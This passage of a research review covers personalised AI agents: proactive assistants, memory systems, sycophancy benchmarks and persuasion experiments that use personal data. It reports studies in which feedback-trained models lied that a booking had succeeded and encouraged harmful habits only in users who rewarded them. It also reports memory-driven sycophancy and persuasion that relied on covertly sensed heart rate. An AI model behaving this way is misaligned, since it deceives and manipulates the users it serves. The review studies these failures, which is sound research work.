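In the first trial, 18 people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all of those in which the system had the highest confidence. But accuracy alone is a weak test, because a version that could neither look up nor revise earlier statements reached 74%. Some errors occurred because the system treated everything in the inbox as evidence about its owner. One participant found a false statement that the system had based on a phishing email and given fairly high confidence.

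Shaikh and colleagues evaluated the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1, a false one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that couldn't search its earlier statements. But a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have done almost as well, scoring 0.18.

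In the second trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They rated 79% of its statements as accurate, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues nonetheless describe the system as calibrated. It erred mostly by being underconfident about true statements. An agent with this fault would ask its user about things it had already worked out correctly, which is annoying but better than signing a lease based on a wrong guess.

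The system's assistant, Gumbo, uses these statements to decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption. Let *P* be the probability that the user would value the suggestion, *B* its benefit, *F* the cost of an unwanted interruption and *M* the cost of withholding useful help. Gumbo interrupts if:

*PB* − (1 − *P*)*F* > −*PM*

This is the same as *P* > *F*/(*B* + *F* + *M*). If *B* is 6, *F* is 4 and *M* is 2, the assistant should interrupt whenever *P* is above one third. The weakness is that the language model estimates all four numbers itself. In practice, too many suggestions passed the test, so Shaikh and colleagues limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute.

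Participants in the screen trial rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another fifth were good ideas that Gumbo failed to carry out. The best suggestions used details that nobody would have typed into a prompt. One participant, who was about to move house, received a plan that worked backwards from the moving date and considered the budget and the roommate, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. This supports Chandra's claim that private records hold useful reasons and constraints. But the trial had no comparison group, and all five participants knew the researchers or knew someone who did.

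### Adapting a model that fits on a phone

Coco's observer needs a powerful desktop graphics card, but the 3-billion-parameter model that Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* can run on a phone. They first had GPT-4.1 play 1,000 invented people going through a week of activities and describing how they would like an assistant to behave. They trained the small model on these descriptions, then adapted it to each user by steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs without changing its weights.

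When a user rejects a suggestion and explains what they wanted, the phone runs both the rejected suggestion and the explanation through the model. It records the model's internal activity for each as a list of numbers. The average for the explanations minus the average for the rejected suggestions gives a direction, *v*. On later requests the phone adds a multiple of this direction to the activity *h*:

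*h′* = *h* + α*v*

The phone stores a separate direction and strength α for each of five kinds of preference, such as timing and tone. Each strength fades over time unless the user gives more feedback.

Xuan and colleagues tested the result on simulated users. The timing score is the share of moments when the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's preference, and the quality score comes from that user's ratings.

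| Version of the small model | Timing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Trained on simulated people | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The same, with five past interactions in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| The same, with steering | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The same, with its weights retrained on the user's choices | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Training on simulated people, which used nobody's private data, produced more than nine-tenths of the improvement in timing between the untrained model and the steered one. Steering added a little, and adding past interactions to the prompt made quality much worse. More personal context can therefore make a small model perform worse if it can't use that context well.

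These scores depend heavily on which model plays the user. GPT-4.1 wrote the training data, and when it also played the users, the steered assistant's timing score was 0.88. The score fell to 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the user and to 0.40 with Llama 3.1 70B. Xuan and colleagues therefore use the simulations to compare methods, not to estimate how real people would respond.

Thirty people also read short illustrated scenarios and chose between a personalised response and an ordinary one. They preferred the personalised response 62% of the time. However, the scenarios came from the invented people's lives, and the participants knew nothing about those people's preferences. Their choices suggest that the trained assistant gave better responses in general, but provide little evidence about the value of tailoring responses to the person who receives them.

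A second experiment with the same people tested this more directly and, unlike the Coco study, had a control group. Ten people used an assistant that adapted after each of ten scenarios, ten used one that never adapted, and ten used one that adapted after every other scenario. The first group gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than the second, and the third group's ratings fell in between. This is reasonable evidence that people notice and like adaptation. But the groups were small, and the people with the fixed assistant kept giving feedback that had no effect, which may have lowered their ratings.

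### What a small device should store

A system on a phone also has to be selective about what it stores. Lee and colleagues built one that stores only items related to a list of the user's preferences, and compared it with a strong conventional search system on four tests. When both used the same 8-billion-parameter model to write answers, their system followed the user's preferences 19 percentage points more often on average. On the test that used Wikipedia articles, it needed 0.27 megabytes, while the conventional system needed 649.

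The memory saving is larger than most phones need. The system checks an item more closely only if its embedding is similar enough to the embedding of at least one preference, and the similarity threshold affects both accuracy and the amount of checking. The table shows the results on the Wikipedia test, with the checking done on a server.

| Similarity threshold | Answers that respected preferences | Memory | Time spent checking items |
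|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.61 MB | 38 minutes |
| 0.2 | 72% | 1.89 MB | 20 minutes |
| 0.3 (the researchers' choice) | 54% | 0.27 MB | 2.6 minutes |
| 0.4 | 48% | 0.01 MB | 1.5 seconds |

Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 would gain 18 points and use an extra 1.6 megabytes, less than a single photograph on many phones. The extra processing is a more serious obstacle. Even at the chosen threshold, the folding phone took a quarter of a second to process each new item, or almost three hours for the 40,000 passages in this test. Keeping nearly everything, with a threshold of 0, gave lower accuracy than a threshold of 0.2.

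The stored items in these tests were Wikipedia articles, web pages and strangers' conversations with chatbots, not personal archives. The researchers supplied the preferences, and a language model judged the answers. A typical question was a request for good compact cars for someone who avoids electric vehicles, and an answer failed if it recommended an electric car.

Such a filter could also discard the records that matter most to the user's interests. If a user lists "quiet" and "near work" as preferences, the filter would keep messages about noise and commuting. It would probably drop the winter transfers to a parent, which match neither preference but are evidence that January's rent will be a problem.

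### Accepted help and useful help

In these trials, help counts as successful when users accept or approve of it, or when a language model predicts that they would. This is evidence about users' preferences, and only indirectly about their interests, because people accept things they later regret, as Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model allows. An agent that learns from approval may also become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear.

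Predicting behaviour has the same limit. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people and trained a model to predict what each person would do next. A language model judged 17% of the predicted sequences to be close to what the person did, or 26% when the predictor was highly confident. That is impressive given how many things a person might do on a phone. But in one of the paper's examples, someone has snoozed an alarm three times and the predicted next action is another snooze. An agent can't tell from this prediction whether to silence the alarm or make it louder.

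Gumbo had the same problem in use. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders so he could discreetly watch a college sports game during working hours. The reminders didn't work, but if they had, he might well have rated them highly. Gumbo's developers joke that an accurate user model could cancel someone's meetings to make time for ice cream, and they disagree about whether that would be a mistake.

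Studies of programmers have measured more than whether they accept suggestions, with mixed results. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, developers understood unprompted suggestions faster than ones they had requested, and felt more productive. Participants in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) also felt more productive with a proactive assistant, but more disrupted. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, a study of 24 developers, well-timed help improved efficiency by 17%. When suggestions came too often, some developers began waiting for the AI instead of attempting problems themselves. Their skills could have declined even if every suggestion they accepted was useful.

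One user had a better experience with Coco, which offered to write quiz questions for her while she was studying new material. She kept using them over the following days. Shao and colleagues cite this as help that builds a person's abilities, and they call for tests that measure learning and lasting benefit. Coco's own training has no such measure, so if she had accepted finished answers more often than quizzes, it would have learned to offer her finished answers.

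## Tests where a user's wishes and interests conflict

Trials that count accepted offers give an agent the same credit for pleasing a user as for serving the user's interests. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ratings and conversation length can mislead in the same way. Evaluators can test fidelity more directly by deciding in advance what the user's interests call for, such as a correct fact, an admission of fault or progress towards a long-term goal, and giving the user a conflicting wish. If adding personal context moves the agent towards the wish, it has made the agent less faithful.

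Most of these tests measure sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Agreement alone isn't evidence of sycophancy. If a user correctly says they can afford a flat at 1,200 a month, the agent should agree.

### A profile just before the question

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built their test around this distinction. They generated 3,298 messages from 953 invented people, each containing a claim and designed to tempt a model into agreeing with that particular person. The messages varied in subject, stakes, the kind of pressure they applied (such as flattery or hostility) and how open the user seemed to disagreement. The researchers labelled each claim in advance as false, disputed or impossible to verify. A language model sorted the replies into seven types,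 from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flagged those that failed to challenge a claim that needed it. It matched the majority human verdict on 92% of the 299 replies that people had also judged.

Fourteen models answered the same messages with different material placed before them.

| Material before the question | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile, one paragraph long | +6.97 |
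| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation that reveals someone's personality, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. If the three levels of openness were equally common, the average rate without a profile was about 22%, so seven points is an increase of about a third. The effect was the same size at medium and high stakes.

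The models agreed more when the profile fitted the person making the claim. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the effect. An agent with personal context always has the right person's profile, and a retrieval system adds to the problem by placing the records closest to the request beside it. The effect shrank when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the distance weakened the profile's influence, or that the conversation had already revealed much of what the profile contained. They call the experiment a stress test because the people were invented and the messages were designed to provoke this behavior. It compares conditions well but can't show how often this happens to real users.

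Researchers often blame sycophancy on the human ratings used in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in 41,783 exchanges from three public datasets. They counted how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so they conclude that raters don't broadly reward flattery.

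One of their figures fits this conclusion poorly. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies to their own questions, the difference was 23.4 points for moral claims the grader judged invalid, compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims. In the dataset that recruited annotators from five countries, the figure for invalid moral claims was −2.3. An agent that learns from its own user is closer to Chatbot Arena, since the person who asks also judges the reply. The researchers didn't train any models on these ratings, so the audit can't explain why a profile increases agreement later.

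Automated grading may also teach models to agree inappropriately. The researchers trained a small model on grades from a second model, which followed written rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with rubrics that emphasised these values, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% after training with rubrics that emphasised the opposite. But the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it.

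### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used context from real people. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent their everyday chatbot queries, an average of about 90 each, through the researchers' website. The researchers then gave five models new questions with either a student's conversations or a memory profile summarised from them.

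The test for agreement sycophancy, meaning overly affirming or flattering replies, used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
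|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

With a profile, Gemini excused the user in about 75% of replies, up from 30%. Jain and colleagues suggest that Llama may have avoided this effect only because it was bad at writing profiles. GPT 5.1 is a better counterexample, since neither kind of context changed its behaviour significantly.

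How well the model understood the user's personality made no significant difference in the two models the researchers checked. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. If so, developers could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction, without removing the context. Unrelated, computer-generated conversations also raised agreement in three models, by 5 to 15 points, whereas the technical conversations in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test slightly lowered it. The two tests had only one model in common and used different questions, so the effect of context length alone is unsettled.

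Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, in which a model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. Two models explained possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views than when it could infer nothing. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students roughly accurately from two weeks of mostly practical queries. Years of private messages would presumably let a model do this for nearly everyone.

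### A long-term goal against an immediate preference

Kelley and Riedl (2026) set up the conflict between wishes and interests most explicitly, in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They had GPT-4o write 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal clashes with an immediate preference. One user, for example, wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts to gradual progress. The flat-hunter who wants the loft but needs an affordable rent after leaving the hospital would fit the same pattern.

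One copy of Qwen3 235B defended the goal, while another played the user and argued for the preference over ten rounds. In the generic version, the defender knew nothing about the user. In the second, it had a profile of the user's background and personality. In the third, the user also argued from simulated personal experience. The defender sided with the preference more often as the rounds went on. The profile alone had no significant effect. In the main estimate, the odds of siding with the preference were about 4.6 times as high when the user argued from personal experience as in the generic version.

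What the user said during the argument had a large effect, but what the agent knew beforehand had no measurable effect. This supports a narrower claim than Kelley and Riedl's conclusion that personalisation gives models a rationale for putting immediate gratification first. Some of the users' arguments may also have been good, yet the test counts it as a failure whenever the agent changes its mind in response. For example, a user who has twice given up on gradual training out of boredom has a reason to try something else, and a sensible trainer would reconsider.

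In shorter tests, nine models answered questions with and without a randomly chosen profile, and another model compared the two replies. The table shows how often the personalised reply scored higher, so 50% means the profile had no effect.

| Task | Emotional validation | Hedging | Siding with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% (accepts how the user frames the problem) |
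| Judging a conflict in which the user was at fault | 64% | 68% | 51% (accepts how the user frames the problem) |
| Debate | Not measured | Not measured | 70% (open to the user's position) |

Personalised advice was warmer and less direct, but it challenged the user's framing more often. In debates, personalised replies were more open to what the user had said. Longer prompts didn't cause this, because in one model the researchers checked, neutral, impersonal text had no effect, while basic demographic facts were enough to cause the change.

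Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, arguing that an adviser uses knowledge of the user to diagnose a problem, while a peer uses it to get along. This is plausible, but each role had its own task, so the task could explain the difference instead. They also class the goal scenarios as a peer setting, although a user who wants help reaching a goal seems to be asking for advice. If they are right, an agent might give sound warnings when the user asks whether to take a flat but drop them when the user just chats about how lovely it is.

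### Memories that intrude

Stored preferences can also make an answer worse even when the user isn't arguing with the model. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts them by how they should affect the answer to a given request. If a user asks about holiday meals, the model should ignore a habit of eating fast food on weekdays, may consider a liking for spicy food, and must respect the user's vegetarian diet.

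*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) defines over-personalisation as giving answers that include irrelevant personal details, repeat the same ones, or defer to the user's beliefs. On its 1,700 questions, adding memory lowered models' scores by 26–61%, and elaborate memory systems generally did worse than plain retrieval. These totals exaggerate the harm, because a model with no memory can't bring up irrelevant memories and so scores almost 100 on that part, and over half the questions test only for repetition. The questions about facts are better evidence of harm. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting a user's factual errors fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to 39 with plain retrieval. The models also gave retrieved memories more than twice as much weight per word as the question itself.

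In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 61–62% of errors in three memory systems occurred after the system had already retrieved the relevant memory, so better search wouldn't solve this problem. Changed preferences caused particular trouble. When a user had replaced an old preference with a new one, the memory system A-Mem retrieved both in 99% of cases, but the 8-billion-parameter model reading them answered correctly only 24% of the time. An agent like this might keep looking for flats near nightlife because its user wanted that three years ago, even though the user has since changed their mind.

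Researchers have tried several fixes. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted memories under headings such as health, finance and housing before a model read them, as described in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. They tested this on *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark that starts every conversation with a fixed list of facts about the user, as assistants such as ChatGPT usually do.

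| Fix | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or condense retrieved memories (Hu and colleagues) | Up to 20% less over-personalisation | The fixes with the largest gains often made models worse at using memories, by up to 8.5% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate (Xiang and colleagues) | Up to 32% better when memory conflicts with evidence | 13–21% worse when memory should be used |
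| Ask the model "Are you sure?" (Xiang and colleagues) | None on average | 10–28% worse on average |
| Drop memories that don't closely resemble the question (Hannoon and colleagues) | Unrelated memories intrude in 24% of answers instead of 56% | Failures to use helpful memories rise from 23% to 71% |
| Sort memories by area of life (Hannoon and colleagues) | Unrelated memories intrude in 8.8 points fewer answers | Almost no effect on sycophancy |

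Sorting is the most attractive of these because its best version also made models slightly better at using helpful memories. But sycophantic failures fell only from 96.5% to about 95%. This isn't surprising, since a user's false belief that landlords can never raise the rent belongs under "housing", the category the model will retrieve from when the user asks about rent.

### Learning from the user's approval

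Except for the one on grading rubrics, these experiments did not change the models' weights. An agent can also train on its user's reactions, as Coco does to learn which offers of help to make, which gives it an incentive to seek approval.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Users gave poor ratings to an assistant that admitted a booking tool had failed, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice.

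The obvious remedies worked badly. Adding safety examples to the therapy model's training data barely changed its behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped lying but talked users out of booking instead. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such people but not how common they are.

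Later evidence comes from real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a training reward based on users' ratings, among other changes. The model began to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It had released the update partly because users in a small trial liked it.

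In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In a sample of 1.5 million, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings might also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI, which would be harder to call a mistake.

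Nobody seems to have repeated the Williams experiment with an adapter trained on one person's device. Williams and colleagues expect adapters for individual users to make the problem worse, with good reason. A shared model has to learn which users reward manipulation, and other people's ratings push it towards better behaviour. A personal adapter is trained on only one user's ratings, so if that user rewards flattery, nothing in the data counteracts it. Williams and colleagues also found that standard tests miss this behaviour, and that detecting it may require someone to check replies to the kinds of users the model trained on. Local training would protect the user's privacy by keeping those conversations from the vendor, but the vendor then couldn't check them for manipulation.

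The therapy experiment used 76,800 starting conversations, whereas one person might rate only a few dozen replies a week. The risk also depends on what the agent learns. Coco mainly learns when to offer help, and one version stores its lessons as plain-language rules that a user could read. An adapter that shapes every reply has more opportunity to learn flattery, and it has no written rules for a user to inspect.

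### Knowing enough to object

An agent also needs personal context to disagree well. For example, an agent that hasn't seen the message about leaving the hospital can't warn its user against signing a two-year lease. Most of the sycophancy tests don't measure this benefit, because their profiles describe what kind of person the user is but contain nothing that would show that the user is wrong.

Kelley and Riedl's advice results are the main evidence on the other side. In eight of the nine models, personalised replies were less likely to accept the user's framing of a problem. But Kelley and Riedl had attached the profiles to the questions at random, so the models based their challenges on traits unrelated to the person who originally asked. A model that reads "anxious" in a profile can attribute almost any problem to anxiety, and the extra disagreement might not help the user.

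One of Xiang and colleagues' tests is closer to the lease case. The user's history contains both a preference and verified evidence against acting on it, and the model has to follow the evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 84% of the time with plain retrieval, 60% when it read the whole history, and less than 1% with a memory system called SuperMemory. So a capable model can use a person's records to go against that person's wishes, but only if the memory system supplies the right records.

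The smaller Qwen3-8B did much worse, following the evidence only 26% of the time even though A-Mem always gave it both the preference and the evidence. This is a particular problem for on-device agents, because a model of that size is much easier to run on a user's own hardware. A user who keeps everything local might have an agent that has read the message about leaving the hospital and still recommends the two-year lease on the loft.

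## Experiments with people: persuasion, reliance and disclosure

An agent that recommends the wrong lease does harm only if its user follows the recommendation. Most sycophancy tests measure models' agreement without human subjects, so they provide little evidence about how people respond. In other studies, people talk with models, and researchers record whether the participants change their minds, follow the advice or reveal more about themselves. If personal information makes a model much better at changing what people think or do, years of private records would give whoever sets an agent's goals great influence over its user, even if the records never left the user's phone.

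### How much personal data adds to persuasion

The best-known result comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). People debated an issue online against either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received demographic facts about the person they were debating. In the version published in 2025, with 900 participants, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal data than against a human without it. The increase in probability is smaller than 81.2%. If 40% of people would agree more with a human opponent after a debate, 81.2% higher odds would raise that to about 55%, not 72%.

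This comparison also changes both the debater and the access to personal data, and GPT-4 may simply argue better than most people. In the preprint, compared with a human who had no personal data, the odds were 21.3% higher for GPT-4 without the data and 81.7% higher for GPT-4 with it. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests that personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%. That is still a large effect, but the estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for GPT-4 without the data ran from 17% lower odds than a human's to 77% higher. Human debaters didn't seem to benefit from the data.

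Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared models with and without personal data directly, and with far more people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

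- They put the person's starting opinion, and the person's own reasons for it, in the model's prompt.
- They trained models on past conversations together with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model, a reward model, to use all of this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence added another 2.3. Each extra factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so personalisation added about as much as one and a half extra claims. The claims weren't always true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

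A small model can be persuasive too. An 8-billion-parameter model moved people by about 9 points, instead of 6, when a reward model without personal data chose its replies. That matched a version of GPT-4o. A good home computer can run an 8-billion-parameter model, but the reward model in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o and so needed a server.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured behaviour instead of opinions. Each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some to the opposite profile, and some were generic. Personalised posts raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment, but they raised more in the second.

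| Experiment | People | Personal data | Compared with | Effect of personalised messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live debates (Salvi and colleagues) | 900 | Demographics | A human without the data | 81.2% higher odds of agreement |
| Political conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 76,977 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Models without the data | 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale |
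| Donation posts, first experiment (Caffier and colleagues) | 658 | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic posts | No significant difference |
| Donation posts, second experiment (Caffier and colleagues) | 642 | The same | Generic posts | 13.7% of the bonus per post, compared with 11.1% |

The gain in the second donation experiment was about a quarter of a cent per post. It is also weak evidence that models can exploit personal data, because the figures in the table combine human posts with posts by GPT-4.5, and only the human posts differed between the two experiments. In the second experiment, members of the public wrote personalised posts for people like themselves and competed for a prize. Readers rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7).

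### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an example from political research by Lin and colleagues. In three experiments, everybody who talked with the chatbot received personalised answers, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that received unpersonalised answers, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant.

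Most of the personal data also had very little detail. The four traits in the donation experiments sorted people into 24 groups, each of which would contain roughly ten million American adults, so a post for older, religious, right-leaning men would still address millions of people. Psychological traits may be more useful than demographics. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) summarises four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 people, in which messages tailored by ChatGPT had more influence than untailored ones.

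Results from advertising are less encouraging for tailoring. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), when advertisements were matched to people's personalities, participants chose the model's version over a human's 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. When the advertisements used appeals meant for everyone, such as authority or scarcity, participants chose the model's version 59.1% of the time. The two experiments used different people and advertisements, so these figures are only roughly comparable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation conflicting, which seems fair.

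A lack of personal data can't fully explain why tailoring adds so little, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions and still gained less than a point. Tailoring may add little when the generic message is already strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI had a significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of 49 groups. Among people who initially opposed the assigned view, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. The human persuaders often relied on stories, questions or their partner's values, but these conversations changed minds no more than those that relied on information.

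Dalmiere and colleagues obtained a result that neither explanation fits well. They had GPT-4 write personalised texts on ten issues, chosen because opinions on them had shifted most in the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. They converted the published odds ratio into a standardised effect to decide how many people they needed:

*d* = ln(1.812) × √3/π ≈ 0.33

An effect of this size is a third of a standard deviation. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, with 835 people across five groups, the observed difference between GPT-4's personalised texts and neutral ones was −0.01. One likely reason is that people read the texts instead of arguing with the model. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a short written message. Dalmiere and colleagues had no group that read unpersonalised texts by GPT-4, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the personal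 data, but it does suggest that having a profile doesn't make a model persuasive by itself.

What an experiment measures also matters, because people can call a message convincing without acting on it. In the donation experiments, persuasiveness ratings correlated with donations at only 0.34–0.38. An agent that handles its user's money and bookings affects behaviour directly, so the donation experiments are closer to its situation than the political ones, even though only ten cents were at stake.

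In both donation experiments, readers found the model's generic posts more persuasive than posts it wrote for the opposite of their own profile. An agent with a seriously wrong user model might therefore persuade less well than an agent with none. The errors tested were extreme, though, and an agent's mistakes about its user would usually be smaller.

These experiments are good evidence that a few facts about a person add little to an already strong argument. But none of them gave a model anything like years of private records, so they don't show what a model could do with someone's debts, quarrels and late-night searches.

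### Tailored explanations and reliance on advice

People can also rely on an assistant by following its advice when they make a decision. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 407 people in the UK, using a scenario in which an invented city planned flood barriers. Participants read an expert recommendation to set aside a budget for the project's risks, decided whether to approve it, and rated their confidence in the experts. After talking with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, they decided again.

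All participants received the same counterarguments, but half of the participants had them explained by the assistant with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. The assistant also used either a neutral tone or a warm one, with praise and emojis. In the neutral tone, tailoring made the assistant less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. In the warm tone, tailoring did not reduce persuasiveness, but the warm, tailored assistant was no more persuasive than the neutral, untailored one.

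The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra material was unrelated to floods. They also announced the tailoring with a phrase such as "Let me explain it based on your background in" followed by the person's field, which may have made people suspicious. An agent might get a different result if it used personal context without mentioning it, by choosing a different argument instead of adding an analogy.

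Reliance was high whether or not the assistant used personal data. In every group, 54–60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. The budget question had no correct answer, so these figures don't show that people decided badly, and the city at risk of flooding was fictional, so the decision had no real consequences. But the assistant overturned most approvals even when it knew nothing about the user. Withholding personal details such as hobbies would therefore do little to protect a user from bad advice.

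### Adapting to the body

Phones, watches and headsets can supply an agent with data that changes during a conversation. The closest test of such data is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen. In two of these conversations, the model received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

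While the sensing was secret, people rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all four conversations, people moved 0.57 points further towards the model's view on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. They moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The results on opinions are less certain, because the researchers didn't apply the same correction to them and the estimate of 0.57 could plausibly be as low as 0.06.

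If the effect is real, the signals may not have caused it. In the experiment, the model received either both the bodily data and the instruction to adapt, or neither. In a preliminary test, judges saw adaptation to emotion in almost every reply when the model had both, in 15% with the instruction alone and in 3% with the data alone. So the data did change the replies, but nobody checked whether the model read people's emotions correctly. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise, and people may have found statements more convincing than questions. Adding a group for which the model received the same instruction but somebody else's heartbeat data would have helped separate these explanations.

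After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice might explain the lower ratings. The effect on opinions did not clearly change, but 24 people are too few to rule out a change. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Telling users that a device collects their heart rate may therefore do little to help them recognise the data's influence on an argument. Wei and colleagues recommend an indicator that shows when an agent uses such data, and a mode that removes both the data and the instructions to act on it.

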